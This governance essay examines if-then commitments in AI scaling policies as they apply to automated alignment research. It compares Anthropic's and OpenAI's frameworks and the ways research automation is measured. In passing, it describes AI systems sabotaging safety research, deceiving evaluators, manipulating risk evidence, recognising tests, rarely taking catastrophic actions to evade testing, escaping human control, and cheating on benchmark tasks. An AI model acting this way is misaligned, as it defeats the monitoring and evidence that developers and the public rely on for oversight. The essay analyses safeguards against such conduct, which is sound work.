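# If-then commitments for automated alignment research

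## What is an if-then commitment, and why apply one to automated alignment research?

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a stated action if a stated condition is met. In AI governance, the condition is usually that a model has a dangerous capability, and the developer usually promises to have a protective measure working before it releases the model or builds a stronger one. Since 2023, several AI companies have published frameworks made up largely of such promises, including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. "Scaling policy" is a convenient name for all of them.

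Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably act as intended and checking that they do. Leading developers want AI systems to take over a growing share of this work. If they succeed, the safety of later models will depend on the research that earlier models did and on how much of it the developer chose to fund. Can if-then commitments, which their designers had mostly applied to safeguards such as access controls and secure servers, also govern a research programme?

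### The form, and one example worked through

Under an if-then commitment, if a model has capability X, its developer must have risk mitigations Y in place. If Y is not ready, the developer delays deployment, further development, or both until it is. Holden Karnofsky, who helped the evaluation nonprofit METR develop the idea in 2023, described this form in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank.

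His main example concerns chemical and biological weapons. The threat is limited because few people know how to make such a weapon, and very few of those would want to. An AI model that could stand in for an expert adviser would give that knowledge to anyone with access to the model.

The trigger, which Karnofsky calls a "tripwire", has to turn that worry into a condition that a model either meets or doesn't. He imagines a malicious person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. A model meets the condition if its advice would give this person a substantial chance, say more than one in ten, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon.

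Nobody can test for that directly, since the experiment would involve making and releasing weapons, so evaluators have to use approximations. They can ask volunteers to carry out the hardest laboratory steps with a harmless pathogen. They can have a human expert give advice over chat, see where it helps most, and build quicker tests from the transcripts. Or they can ask the model questions about biology and chemistry, which was the usual method in 2024. A poor score on easy questions is reassuring, but a good score is only weak evidence of the capability. A model may also fail under one prompt and succeed with a better prompt, some extra training or more tools. Karnofsky therefore allows for a buffer, so that the duty begins when the tests suggest the capability is close.

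The safeguards in this example are protection against misuse and protection against theft. Even a determined user must reliably fail to get weapons advice from the model. A terrorist group must also be very unlikely to obtain the model's weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model, because anyone who has them can undo the training that makes the model refuse such requests. Developers can test the protection against misuse by having a "red team" try to break it, and they can measure their security against guidelines published by the research organisation RAND.

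A developer that cannot provide these protections should not deploy or even store the model until it can, which probably means pausing development once warning signs appear. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) gives a similar example but separates the consequences for misuse and theft. A developer unable to prevent misuse would withhold the model from its own staff as well as from customers. If it could not prevent theft, it would secure the weights as well as it could and build no more models with such capabilities until its security was good enough.

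### What the form was meant to achieve

If-then commitments were politically attractive because people who disagree about when a danger will arrive can still agree on what should happen if it does. Someone who expects AI that can give weapons advice next year can expect the commitment to produce serious safeguards soon, while someone who thinks such AI is a fantasy can expect it to require little more than some testing. METR pitched the idea both to people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and to people who thought it was too early to worry.

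If-then commitments also help companies plan. A company that expects the capability in a given number of years can work backwards to see which safeguards it must start building and how many people it must hire. According to the Carnegie Endowment primer, Anthropic found that its security, red-teaming and interpretability teams had to expand quickly to have a reasonable chance of meeting its next set of requirements in time.

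Anthropic (2026), announcing version 3.0 of its policy on 24 February 2026, credited the earlier versions with pushing it to build better filters against weapons-related content. But it had found its capability thresholds far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such a study ended. People can agree on an "if" for years and still disagree about whether it has happened. In version 3.0, Anthropic turned its plans for future safeguards into public goals that it grades itself on, rather than hard commitments.

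Karnofsky had already conceded much of this. He did not expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. He also accepted that early commitments might contain escape clauses letting a developer stop complying if a rival outside the system is close to building something more capable. And he thought if-then commitments were better suited to dangers that can be named and prevented in advance than to harms that build up through many small incidents, for which he considered them a poor fit.

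### Alignment research, and AI that does it

Developers shape the behaviour of AI models partly through human judgements of what the models produce, which works only as long as people can tell good output from bad. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the announcement of a new research team, says that people will not be able to reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves, so existing techniques will not work for such systems. Alignment researchers are looking for techniques that will. They use AI systems to help people evaluate other AI systems, search automatically for bad behaviour and its traces inside a model, and deliberately train misaligned models to check whether their tests detect them.

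The new team aimed to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". OpenAI would then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up its work and align more capable systems step by step.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave the fullest argument for automating alignment research, rather than leaving it to humans, in a 2025 essay. He borrows from Jan Leike, who co-led the OpenAI team, the idea of a "minimum viable product" for alignment: AI that safely performs all the cognitive tasks of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. If humans could work out unaided how to build a safe superintelligence, they could also build this more modest system, since it is no harder to build, and finish the job with its help. They might also manage to build the modest system even if they could never build a safe superintelligence alone. Carlsmith adds that everyone assumes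 AI will gradually take over the work of making AI more capable, so it would be odd to rely only on human labour for safety.

The argument is sound, but it only compares routes and does not show that any of them is fast enough. Automation in Carlsmith's sense also allows people to stay involved. AI systems could do all the research while people evaluate it and step in when they see a problem. He reserves the word "hand-off" for the point at which humans no longer play a meaningful part in ensuring that the research is safe or good. Evaluating the research well is a serious challenge, and Carlsmith expects it to be harder for conceptual work than for experiments.

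Some alignment research is already automated. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, describes an experiment in which AI agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers measured how much of the gap was closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using roughly $18,000 of computing. Humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, so the experiment is evidence about carrying out research more than about directing it. The result also did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", able to do well-defined tasks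 that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By March 2028, it aims to have a full automated researcher that works on both deep learning and alignment under human supervision.

### Why join the two ideas

Pairing deep learning with alignment creates a problem because the same system would speed up both. Fortune (2026) reported that some people think AI that improves AI could bring a breakthrough in safety, while many safety experts fear such AI.

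*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes six triggers for if-then commitments. Karnofsky chose them because each posed a plausible threat of very high damage, called for safeguards that are hard to build, and might arrive soon. He disclosed that he is married to the president of Anthropic and has financial exposure to both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. One of the six triggers is the automation of AI research, which a model can meet under either of two tests. Under the substitution test, the model can do all the work of a top company's main capability research teams at similar total cost. Under the acceleration test, AI capabilities improve dramatically faster than they did in 2022–2024, by whatever mechanism.

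The leading teams of 2024 probably had no more than a few hundred researchers and engineers each. Karnofsky estimates that a model that could replace them might be equivalent to adding hundreds of thousands more. The other dangers he lists could then arrive in quick succession. Fast-changing methods might make models with dangerous goals more likely, and a lead of a few months might give one company or country vastly more capable AI than anyone else. Karnofsky calls the most serious of these risks speculative and highly debatable, but he thinks it may be important to prepare for them in advance because there may be no time to do so later.

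One of the preparations he lists is a plan for avoiding and detecting power-seeking by misaligned models, ideally backed by a wide consensus of alignment researchers. This differs from the weapons example, where filters and secure storage are hard to perfect but engineers know roughly what they are building. Researchers have yet to discover a dependable way to detect a scheming model. METR noted in 2023 that protection against AI that automates AI research might require major advances in basic safety science over a long and unpredictable period, and that a policy might therefore have to promise an indefinite pause.

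Automation might shorten that time. A developer with a very large staff of AI researchers can assign some of them to alignment, so the automation that raises the danger also supplies labour for dealing with it. Carlsmith thinks that using AI to speed up capabilities research while safety research still depends on slow and scarce human labour would probably lead to disaster, unless little safety work is needed or developers hold back.

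However, the event itself does not ensure that the new labour goes to safety. The developer decides how to use it, probably under the heaviest competitive pressure it has ever faced. Among the ways the whole approach could fail, Carlsmith lists a developer that has excellent automated alignment researchers but gives them too little time, computing power or staff. Statements of intent do not guard against this. In June 2026, Anthropic said in a passage quoted by Scientific American that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development so that alignment research can keep up, but this does not commit anyone to use that option. A company could announce that it plans to use AI for safety and then devote nearly all of its AI labour to capabilities without breaking a promise.

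Early commitments may lock in the wrong things. Karnofsky warned that the safeguards of 2024 could look ill-conceived after a year or two, and research agendas go out of date faster than security measures. He also argued that many different threats call for the same measures, so a commitment can be useful without perfect foresight. That argument applies reasonably well to commitments of computing power, staff and time, which nearly any research agenda will need, but poorly to commitments to particular methods.

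### What a commitment has to state

A usable commitment must state a trigger, an obligation and a consequence. The trigger establishes when the obligation begins, and the obligation must be definite enough for people to tell whether the developer has met it. The consequence is what happens if the developer falls short, and it is the easiest part to leave out.

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies to adapt, shows the parts of an if-then commitment together. Its trigger is a model's ability to automate the development of frontier AI in a way that could outpace safety and alignment measures. The template leaves the exact definition blank. Before using such a model, even internally, the developer must publish a plan to ensure that alignment techniques keep pace with capabilities. It must also produce a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence,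 that the model will not cause unacceptable outcomes such as sabotaging safety research. Until the required protections exist, the developer halts development and deployment of frontier models as needed.

This is close to what a commitment on automated alignment research would look like. Its weakness is that the template requires a plan from the developer but does not specify how much alignment work the plan must contain or who decides whether it is good enough. METR itself cautions that this part of the template may not be adequate for companies at the frontier.

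One way to fill the gap is with an input commitment, which promises effort, such as a share of computing power or a number of staff. Another is an outcome commitment, which promises a result, such as a working method or a demonstrated level of safety. OpenAI's 2023 announcement had elements of both. The company said it was dedicating 20% of the computing power it had secured up to that date to the problem over four years. It also set a goal of solving the core technical challenges in the same four years, while admitting that it was "not guaranteed to succeed". Neither part was an if-then commitment, because the work was to begin at once and failure carried no penalty.

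Promises of effort are easier to check, at least if the company keeps records and shows them to someone, but they still need careful drafting. OpenAI's 20% was a share of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, so if its computing power had since grown tenfold, the same amount would have been 2% of the total. A developer can also put in every promised hour without learning anything useful.

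A promised result is worth more if it comes, but someone has to recognise it. OpenAI's footnote on what would count as a solution required evidence and arguments that convince the machine learning and safety community. That standard is sensible but very hard to apply on a deadline. No researcher can honestly guarantee a discovery by a given date, but a developer can promise not to go beyond a certain point without one. The developer is then committing to the consequence, which is to wait until the research succeeds, and not to the success itself.

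## What must developers now do when AI can automate research?

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has promised to do a specific amount of alignment research once AI can automate research. Anthropic came closer in 2025 than it does now. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect on 14 May 2025, required the company to argue that it had misalignment under control once a model could do a junior researcher's job. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July 2026, contains plans for security, monitoring, testing and reporting, and recommendations that the company will not promise to follow on its own. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 requires little more than security controls at its first level of AI research capability.

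### Anthropic's affirmative case in 2025

Version 2.2 had two thresholds for AI research. A model reached the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. It reached the upper one, AI R&D-5, if it could dramatically accelerate "effective scaling", the combined gain from more computing power and better algorithms.

At the lower threshold, Anthropic had to meet its ASL-3 Security Standard, which protects model weights against theft by attackers other than states. (AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, are Anthropic's tiers of safeguards.) It also had to develop an "affirmative case", a document that would identify the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explain how Anthropic had reduced those risks to acceptable levels. The case would draw on evidence about the model's capabilities and alignment, and on the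 monitoring and other safeguards around the model.

The affirmative case mattered more than the security standard. Anthropic explains in its changelog that the danger at AI R&D-4 comes from AI systems carrying out sabotage inside the company on their own initiative, and generally does not depend on anyone stealing the weights. Securing a server does little to stop a model that already has legitimate access to it, so the developer needs another reason to think the model won't attempt sabotage or wouldn't succeed.

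A duty to make such a case can lead to alignment research even if the duty doesn't mention it. Suppose a model could do the junior researcher's job, but the available tests could not distinguish a trustworthy model from one that behaves well because it recognises the test. Anthropic would have needed better tests, or restrictions tight enough that the model's motives mattered less. Finding better tests is alignment research, but tightening restrictions is mostly engineering and would often have been the quicker way to complete the case. The duty therefore put pressure on Anthropic to do alignment research but did not guarantee that it would.

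Anthropic also had to prepare. It set a checkpoint for when a model could do a wide range of software engineering tasks lasting two to eight hours. By the time a model reached that checkpoint, Anthropic would aim to be at or near ASL-3 security, publish an update on its progress and begin testing for the full thresholds. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready, the company would act promptly to reduce the risk to acceptable levels in the meantime.

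The duties at the upper threshold were less definite. Anthropic required at least ASL-4 security, enough to stop theft by states, but had not yet fully defined ASL-4. It only "expected" to require an affirmative case there too. The clearest duty to make a case about misalignment therefore applied to the less powerful of the two kinds of AI researcher.

### What replaced it

Anthropic rewrote the policy in version 3.0, in February 2026. Earlier versions had committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. Anthropic now argued that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy's table of thresholds therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry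 should do. Anthropic says of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Version 3.4 no longer has the entry-level researcher threshold, only a single threshold for automated research and development that is closer to the old upper one. Anthropic adds that it may be sensible to introduce earlier thresholds that are easier to measure and carry lighter duties.

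The argument about misalignment is now in a separate row of the table, on AI systems in high-stakes settings. That row applies when people rely heavily on an AI system, give it extensive access to sensitive assets, and cannot dismiss the possibility that it could carry out catastrophic sabotage. Anthropic expects this to happen first inside AI companies, where a model might influence the training of its successors and the evidence about their safety. An AI system doing alignment research could meet these conditions well before it could replace a research staff, so in this respect the new trigger suits automated alignment research better than the old one did.

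However, the duty attached to the trigger is weaker. Anthropic's own plan is to describe its models' capabilities and propensities, its monitoring and the overall level of risk in regular Risk Reports. The demand for a strong argument that AI systems will not carry out dangerous sabotage is in the industry column, and Anthropic expects to meet it but does not guarantee that it will.

In practice, Anthropic still makes the argument. The misalignment chapter of its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, builds its case from eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe misalignment running throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have escaped detection. The chapter also covers the weaknesses of the case, including the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. Claude, Anthropic's own model,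 reviews the assessment in the same chapter. An affirmative case under version 2.2 might have looked much the same.

A weak argument now has different consequences. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to explain how it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. Under version 3.4, it must state how much risk remains and explain whether the benefits justify it, so it can report a high risk and continue. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must approve the report if the case for continuing relies heavily on the claim that other companies' models create similar risks anyway.

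Some observers thought the exchange reasonable. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, judged it better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow. GovAI valued the added transparency but noted that the new documents still rely largely on self-reporting, and worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. A personal post from inside Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that the company had always been able to revise its policy and had warned that it might withdraw key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The promise of an affirmative case was always conditional, but outsiders could ask to see the case while the promise was in force.

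### Anthropic's plan at the new threshold

Version 3.4 defines its threshold using Anthropic's own forms of the substitution and acceleration tests, and meeting either test is enough to reach it. The company column then lists several kinds of work.

Anthropic will "resource and complete" ambitious security research projects ("moonshots") that aim for unprecedented protection against the world's best-resourced attackers. It will also collect logs of all critical AI development activity in one place, which it calls "eyes on everything". AI will search these logs for security threats, worrying behaviour by employees or AI systems, and training processes or data that conflict with the constitution, Anthropic's public document on how its models should behave.

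*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) connects the logging plan to a warning in the documents for Anthropic's stock market listing that, as Claude speeds up the company's work, Anthropic may lose sight of some processes until no group of people can easily understand or control them. Central logs would help, but people could read only a small part of them, so the plan relies on AI to do safety work. It sets no standard for how reliable that AI must be, although the August Risk Report has a section on evaluating the company's automated monitoring.

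Anthropic also plans systematic alignment assessments of Claude's behaviour and propensities, using mechanistic interpretability (the study of the computations inside a model) and adversarial tests of its own auditing methods. Testing the methods is important because an audit that finds no problem is reassuring only if it would have found one that existed.

Another plan concerns jailbreaks, which are ways to get around a model's safeguards. Anthropic wants its internal testers to outperform all the participants in its established bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) lists a goal of this kind for filters against chemical and biological weapons advice, and the company marked that goal complete on 6 October 2026. The work may prevent serious misuse, but it reveals little about whether a model doing research can be trusted.

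Finally, Anthropic will publish the status of all this work and any notable findings in its Risk Reports, subject to review by at least one expert and disinterested outside party.

Reaching the threshold probably does not create a new duty to do most of these things. A footnote explains that the company column summarises commitments found elsewhere and should not be read as adding any. Much of the detail is in the Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose contents Anthropic treats as public goals. The row sets no deadline for acting after the threshold is met, and no minimum budget or staff.

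The reporting duties are more definite. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering any internal model it is deploying for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic determines that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. These rules don't distinguish between alignment and capabilities research, so they cover a model doing either on a large scale. When Anthropic describes a safeguard in a Risk Report, it must either keep following that description or track and report noteworthy changes.

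Crossing the threshold adds a reporting requirement. Version 3.4 calls a model that crosses it "highly capable", and a Risk Report on such a model must go to an outside reviewer if the redactions would prevent readers from judging Anthropic's conclusions. The reviewer receives a version with only legally necessary redactions, and Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. Other commitments, including one to delay development, depend on Anthropic's position relative to its competitors.

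### The recommendations for the whole industry

The industry column sets a much higher standard. At the automated research threshold, a frontier developer should make a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state would not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the developer's products or stealing its model weights. Anthropic thinks this would probably require security around SL4, a high level on RAND's scale. The developer should also be able to stop everyone who works there, including the chief executive and the most privileged technical staff, from using AI to cause a catastrophe.

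The argument must also cover the models themselves. A developer should show that it has not trained them, deliberately or by accident, to have dangerous goals, or that they are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. Anthropic warns that by this stage AI systems might do much of the research and analysis behind the risk assessment and also be very good at deception. It therefore recommends very high standards of evidence and careful analysis of whether AI systems have manipulated the key evidence.

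If a model doing automated alignment research designs a safety test, runs it on its successor and writes up the result, the developer has to decide whether to trust the model before relying on the result. Someone must independently check enough of the work, while the volume of AI research may be growing much faster than the number of people able to judge it.

Anthropic has not promised to meet this standard by itself. It does expect to meet the recommendations in the industry column for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and for the more basic chemical and biological weapons threshold. For automated research, where its recommendations are most demanding, it expects only to lead the industry in practices that reduce risk, and says it cannot guarantee the safety level of AI this advanced.

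### What Anthropic did in November 2026

These duties stopped being hypothetical on 10 November 2026, when Anthropic told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it had met the threshold. According to the filing, as quoted by Zinner, the company based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models. A day earlier, in the safety documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, it had said that it did not think that model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Two days after the filing, the newest dated entry on Anthropic's policy page was still the August Risk Report, so version 3.4 appears to have remained in force.

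The statements are compatible, but they leave it unclear what Anthropic must now do. The extra review requirement applies to a Risk Report that covers a highly capable model, and Anthropic had not named such a model. On a strict reading, the company could have met its threshold without yet being bound by the main reporting rule that depends on that threshold. Anthropic said it was evaluating the implications and would publish further reports.

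Some outside review had already taken place. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. METR had seen the private version of the report and extensive other data. Anthropic could redact non-public information from METR's post, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether its own findings depended significantly on the redacted information.

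Disclosure is especially awkward in this area. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that heavy redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that revealing exactly what was speeding up Anthropic's research could help others go faster too. That is a real reason for secrecy, although secrecy also suits the company commercially. McCandlish promised a further report on where Anthropic stood against its policy.

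At the end of November, Anthropic went beyond anything in its plan for the threshold. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by its chief executive (Amodei, 2026), describes voluntary, unilateral steps that the company hoped to formalise over time. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, reports that Anthropic postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. It wanted the time to improve its security and the quality of its alignment. According to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA*, Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. It had also moved dozens of employees to security, safeguards and alignment, with more than 100 others to follow.

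These steps could give alignment research much more time and labour, but the threshold does not seem to have prompted the delay. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month in its listing documents of 26 October, two weeks before it declared the threshold met. The staff figures also combine three kinds of work, so they do not show how many people went to alignment.

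Anthropic also adopted a new if-then commitment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Alignment, security and safety research can begin at once, so the rule briefly reserves some of the new AI labour for safety. Amodei calls the rule an experiment. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as capabilities research. The objection is fair, because some projects will serve both safety and capabilities.

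### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's 2025 framework treats "AI self-improvement" as one of its main categories of dangerous capability, alongside biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks. A model reaches the High level when its effect, relative to how OpenAI's researchers worked in 2024, is like giving each of them a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant.

According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the new version, a model that reaches High in self-improvement requires only security controls. A model that reaches High in cyber capability probably also requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. On this reading, OpenAI would have to guard against misalignment in a skilled hacking model but perhaps not in a model that did much of OpenAI's research.

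One possible exception concerns "Long-range Autonomy," which OpenAI lists among the capabilities it wants to study further. Its potential response is to require a report on misalignment safeguards for a model that has this capability and is also High or Critical in one of the main categories, which include self-improvement. But according to the commentary, it is unclear whether OpenAI would apply this response, or even measure the capability.

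The controls that High requires are mostly general principles, such as giving each user as little access as possible and having outside auditors check security regularly. They mainly protect against thieves and intruders. But a model that does research is already inside the company, which is why Anthropic regarded sabotage as the main danger at its own lower threshold.

Even where OpenAI clearly requires misalignment safeguards, it has not settled how good they must be. They should "sufficiently minimize" the risk that a misaligned model escapes human control and causes severe harm, a phrase vague enough to fit almost any capability at any level. To show that it has met this standard, OpenAI can use one or more of several claims, some of which rest on behavioural tests or the record of earlier models. The commentary's objection is that a scheming model might take catastrophic actions so rarely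 that none appeared during testing. Still, the new framework at least discusses misalignment during internal use, whereas the previous version had a single sentence on alignment.

OpenAI had not specified the safeguards it would need at the Critical level of self-improvement, which is roughly fully automated AI research. Its framework instead requires the company to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The halt could strongly encourage alignment research if the eventual standard required good evidence of alignment. But OpenAI would write the standard itself, and the framework sets no minimum for it.

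OpenAI's disclosure duties are also narrower than Anthropic's. For major deployments, OpenAI will publish the scope of its testing, its results in each main category and the reasoning behind its decision. For models beyond High, it will also describe the safeguards. Anthropic's rules explicitly cover internal models used for large-scale autonomous research, while OpenAI's don't make clear whether a model kept for its own researchers counts as a major deployment. OpenAI brings in third-party reviewers only if it thinks a deployment warrants them.

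### Does either policy require more alignment research?

The table sorts the duties by kind. "None stated" means that the part of the policy dealing with AI research contains no such duty.

| Duty | Anthropic 2.2 (May 2025), lower threshold | Anthropic 3.4 (July 2026), company plan | Anthropic 3.4, industry recommendations | OpenAI (April 2025), self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | ASL-3 standard | Ambitious security research | Roughly RAND SL4, plus controls on insiders | Security controls at High |
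| Monitoring | As needed for the affirmative case | Central logs, searched by AI | Stronger internal monitoring and restrictions | None clearly required at High |
| Argument | Affirmative case that misalignment risk is acceptable | Risk assessment, weighed against benefits | Strong argument covering users, insiders and the models' goals | Possibly a misalignment report for autonomous models |
| Disclosure | Key materials, with sensitive details removed | Regular Risk Reports, with some external review | None stated | Results and safeguards for major deployments |
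| Delay | No training or deployment without adequate safeguards, but interim measures allowed | None stated; separate clauses depend on competitors | None stated | Halt at Critical until OpenAI specifies adequate safeguards |
| Alignment research | None stated | Alignment assessments, with no amount fixed | None stated, though the argument needs evidence about the models' goals | None stated |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies barely require them to do more alignment research. Anthropic's alignment assessments count as alignment research, and its tests of its own auditing methods could lead to better ones. But Anthropic could carry out its plan without expanding the assessments, even if its capabilities research grew tenfold. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI might have firmer duties, so the same may not be true of the whole industry.

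A scaling policy can include projects that might fail, so its form does not explain the omission. In the same column as the alignment assessments, Anthropic plans to "resource and complete" security projects that it describes as ambitious and possibly unconventional. It could have written a similar line about alignment without promising a discovery.

Requiring developers to argue that their models are safe can fill part of the gap. If a developer needs good evidence of safety to continue, and stronger models make that evidence harder to obtain, it will have to keep improving its methods. Version 2.2 applied some of this pressure through the affirmative case. Version 3.4 puts the most demanding form of the requirement in the industry column, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone. The employees whom Anthropic moved in November may do more for alignment than any of these clauses,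 but the company could move them back without breaking a commitment in its scaling policy.

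## Which measurements could show that AI has automated AI research?

A company can measure how far AI has automated its research in several ways. It can test models on set tasks, count how much of its own work they do, ask whether they could replace its research staff, or measure how fast its models are improving. Because these measures can give different results, Anthropic could say one day in November 2026 that its newest model probably did not meet the threshold for automated research, and the next day that the company did. Whoever writes an if-then commitment has to choose among these measures in advance, and the choice can move the start of the duty by many months.

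### Task tests

The best-known task test measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate. METR gives a model many tasks, mainly in software engineering, and estimates each task's length as the time a skilled person would need. It then fits a curve of the model's chance of success against task length and finds the length at which the chance is 50%. METR also takes an 80% horizon from the same curve, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that this horizon is always much shorter.

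The choice of success rate can decide whether a model meets a trigger. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of about 4 hours and 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Suppose a company had set a trigger at two hours, the lower end of the checkpoint in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, without stating a success rate. It could have argued either that Opus 4.5 was well past the trigger or that it was about an hour and a half short.

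Long tasks are also scarce. METR's suite had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more until January 2026, when METR raised the number to 31. METR's estimate for Opus 4.5 had an upper limit of over 20 hours, which METR attributed to noise from limited data. By June 2026, Anthropic was reporting that Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours, at the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks.

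That month, METR reported a time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated. A trigger set at 40 hours, one working week, would fall between the first two values, so whether the developer had to act on its commitment would depend only on the scoring rule.

Both obvious ways to score cheating are unsatisfactory. If it counts as failure, a model that cheats more will seem less capable, and a duty meant to guard against misaligned AI researchers will start later. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. A developer could use the score that counts cheating as failure to measure capability, and treat frequent cheating as a separate trigger, but it would have to write this rule down before seeing the results.

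Some tests are closer to research. In CORE-Bench, for example, a model gets the code and data behind a published paper and must reproduce the results. AI systems had a success rate of about 20% in 2024. Fifteen months later they had saturated the benchmark, meaning they scored too high for it to distinguish between models. In another test, run by Anthropic, models try to speed up the training of an AI model. IFP, a US think tank, reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's models now significantly outperform people given the same amount of time.

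These tests mostly cover carrying out research. IFP explains that models of research automation usually separate software engineering from "research taste", the ability to decide which experiments are worth trying. AI systems seem to be improving quickly at both, but the evidence on taste is less clear. A task with a clear measure of success also leaves out much of the work of finding a good question. Task tests can therefore show early on that AI systems are acquiring research skills, but they can't show that those systems have changed how fast a company does research. Anthropic says that showing this requires evidence from inside AI companies.

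### The share of work that AI does

In September 2026, Anthropic published a prototype of such evidence, the R&D Automation Index. It uses a scale developed by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The scale runs from AL0, where AI is not involved, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL3, AI can do large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, where AI "leads", it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

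According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal work records. Claude led under 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. By August, more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, but no area Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, which makes this steep rise less reliable as a trigger than it looks. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledged the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of any standard method. A new model might rate the same records differently from its predecessor. To tell whether a rise came from the work or from the new rater, Anthropic would have to re-rate old records with the new model or have people check a sample.

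The total amount of work can change as well. Suppose a team keeps doing 100 tasks a month by hand, while agents add 35 tasks that nobody would otherwise have done. AI now leads 26% of the team's work without having replaced anyone. The extra tasks may be valuable, but the percentage doesn't measure their value.

OpenAI bases its claim to have an automated research intern on similar evidence. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday. The median researcher, ranked by use, used more than $600 worth of AI a day at OpenAI's public prices. Agents had taken on a wider range of work since January, but high-level planning was still a minimal part of their output.

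An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running, whether or not it makes progress. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* also notes that the 3.1 figure shows how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. OpenAI's data on success are more useful. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them, and found that success rates generally rose between January and July. But people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The figures also leave out tasks whose outcome the classifier could not determine.

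The intern claim would make a poor trigger as it stands. OpenAI's announcement does not specify how often the system must succeed at tasks that would take a person a few days, or how much help it may have, so OpenAI could reasonably have declared the goal met some months earlier or later.

Even an accurate measure of output would not measure progress. Kwa, a METR researcher, discusses this problem for code, though not all of his colleagues agree with him. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and each piece of code needs a fixed amount of other work, such as deciding what to try. If coding became instant, they could spend all their time on the other work and do twice as much research. A company that has several times as much code must therefore have changed how it works, or some of the extra code must be contributing little. OpenAI likewise expects the tasks that are hardest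 to automate to take more of its researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks.

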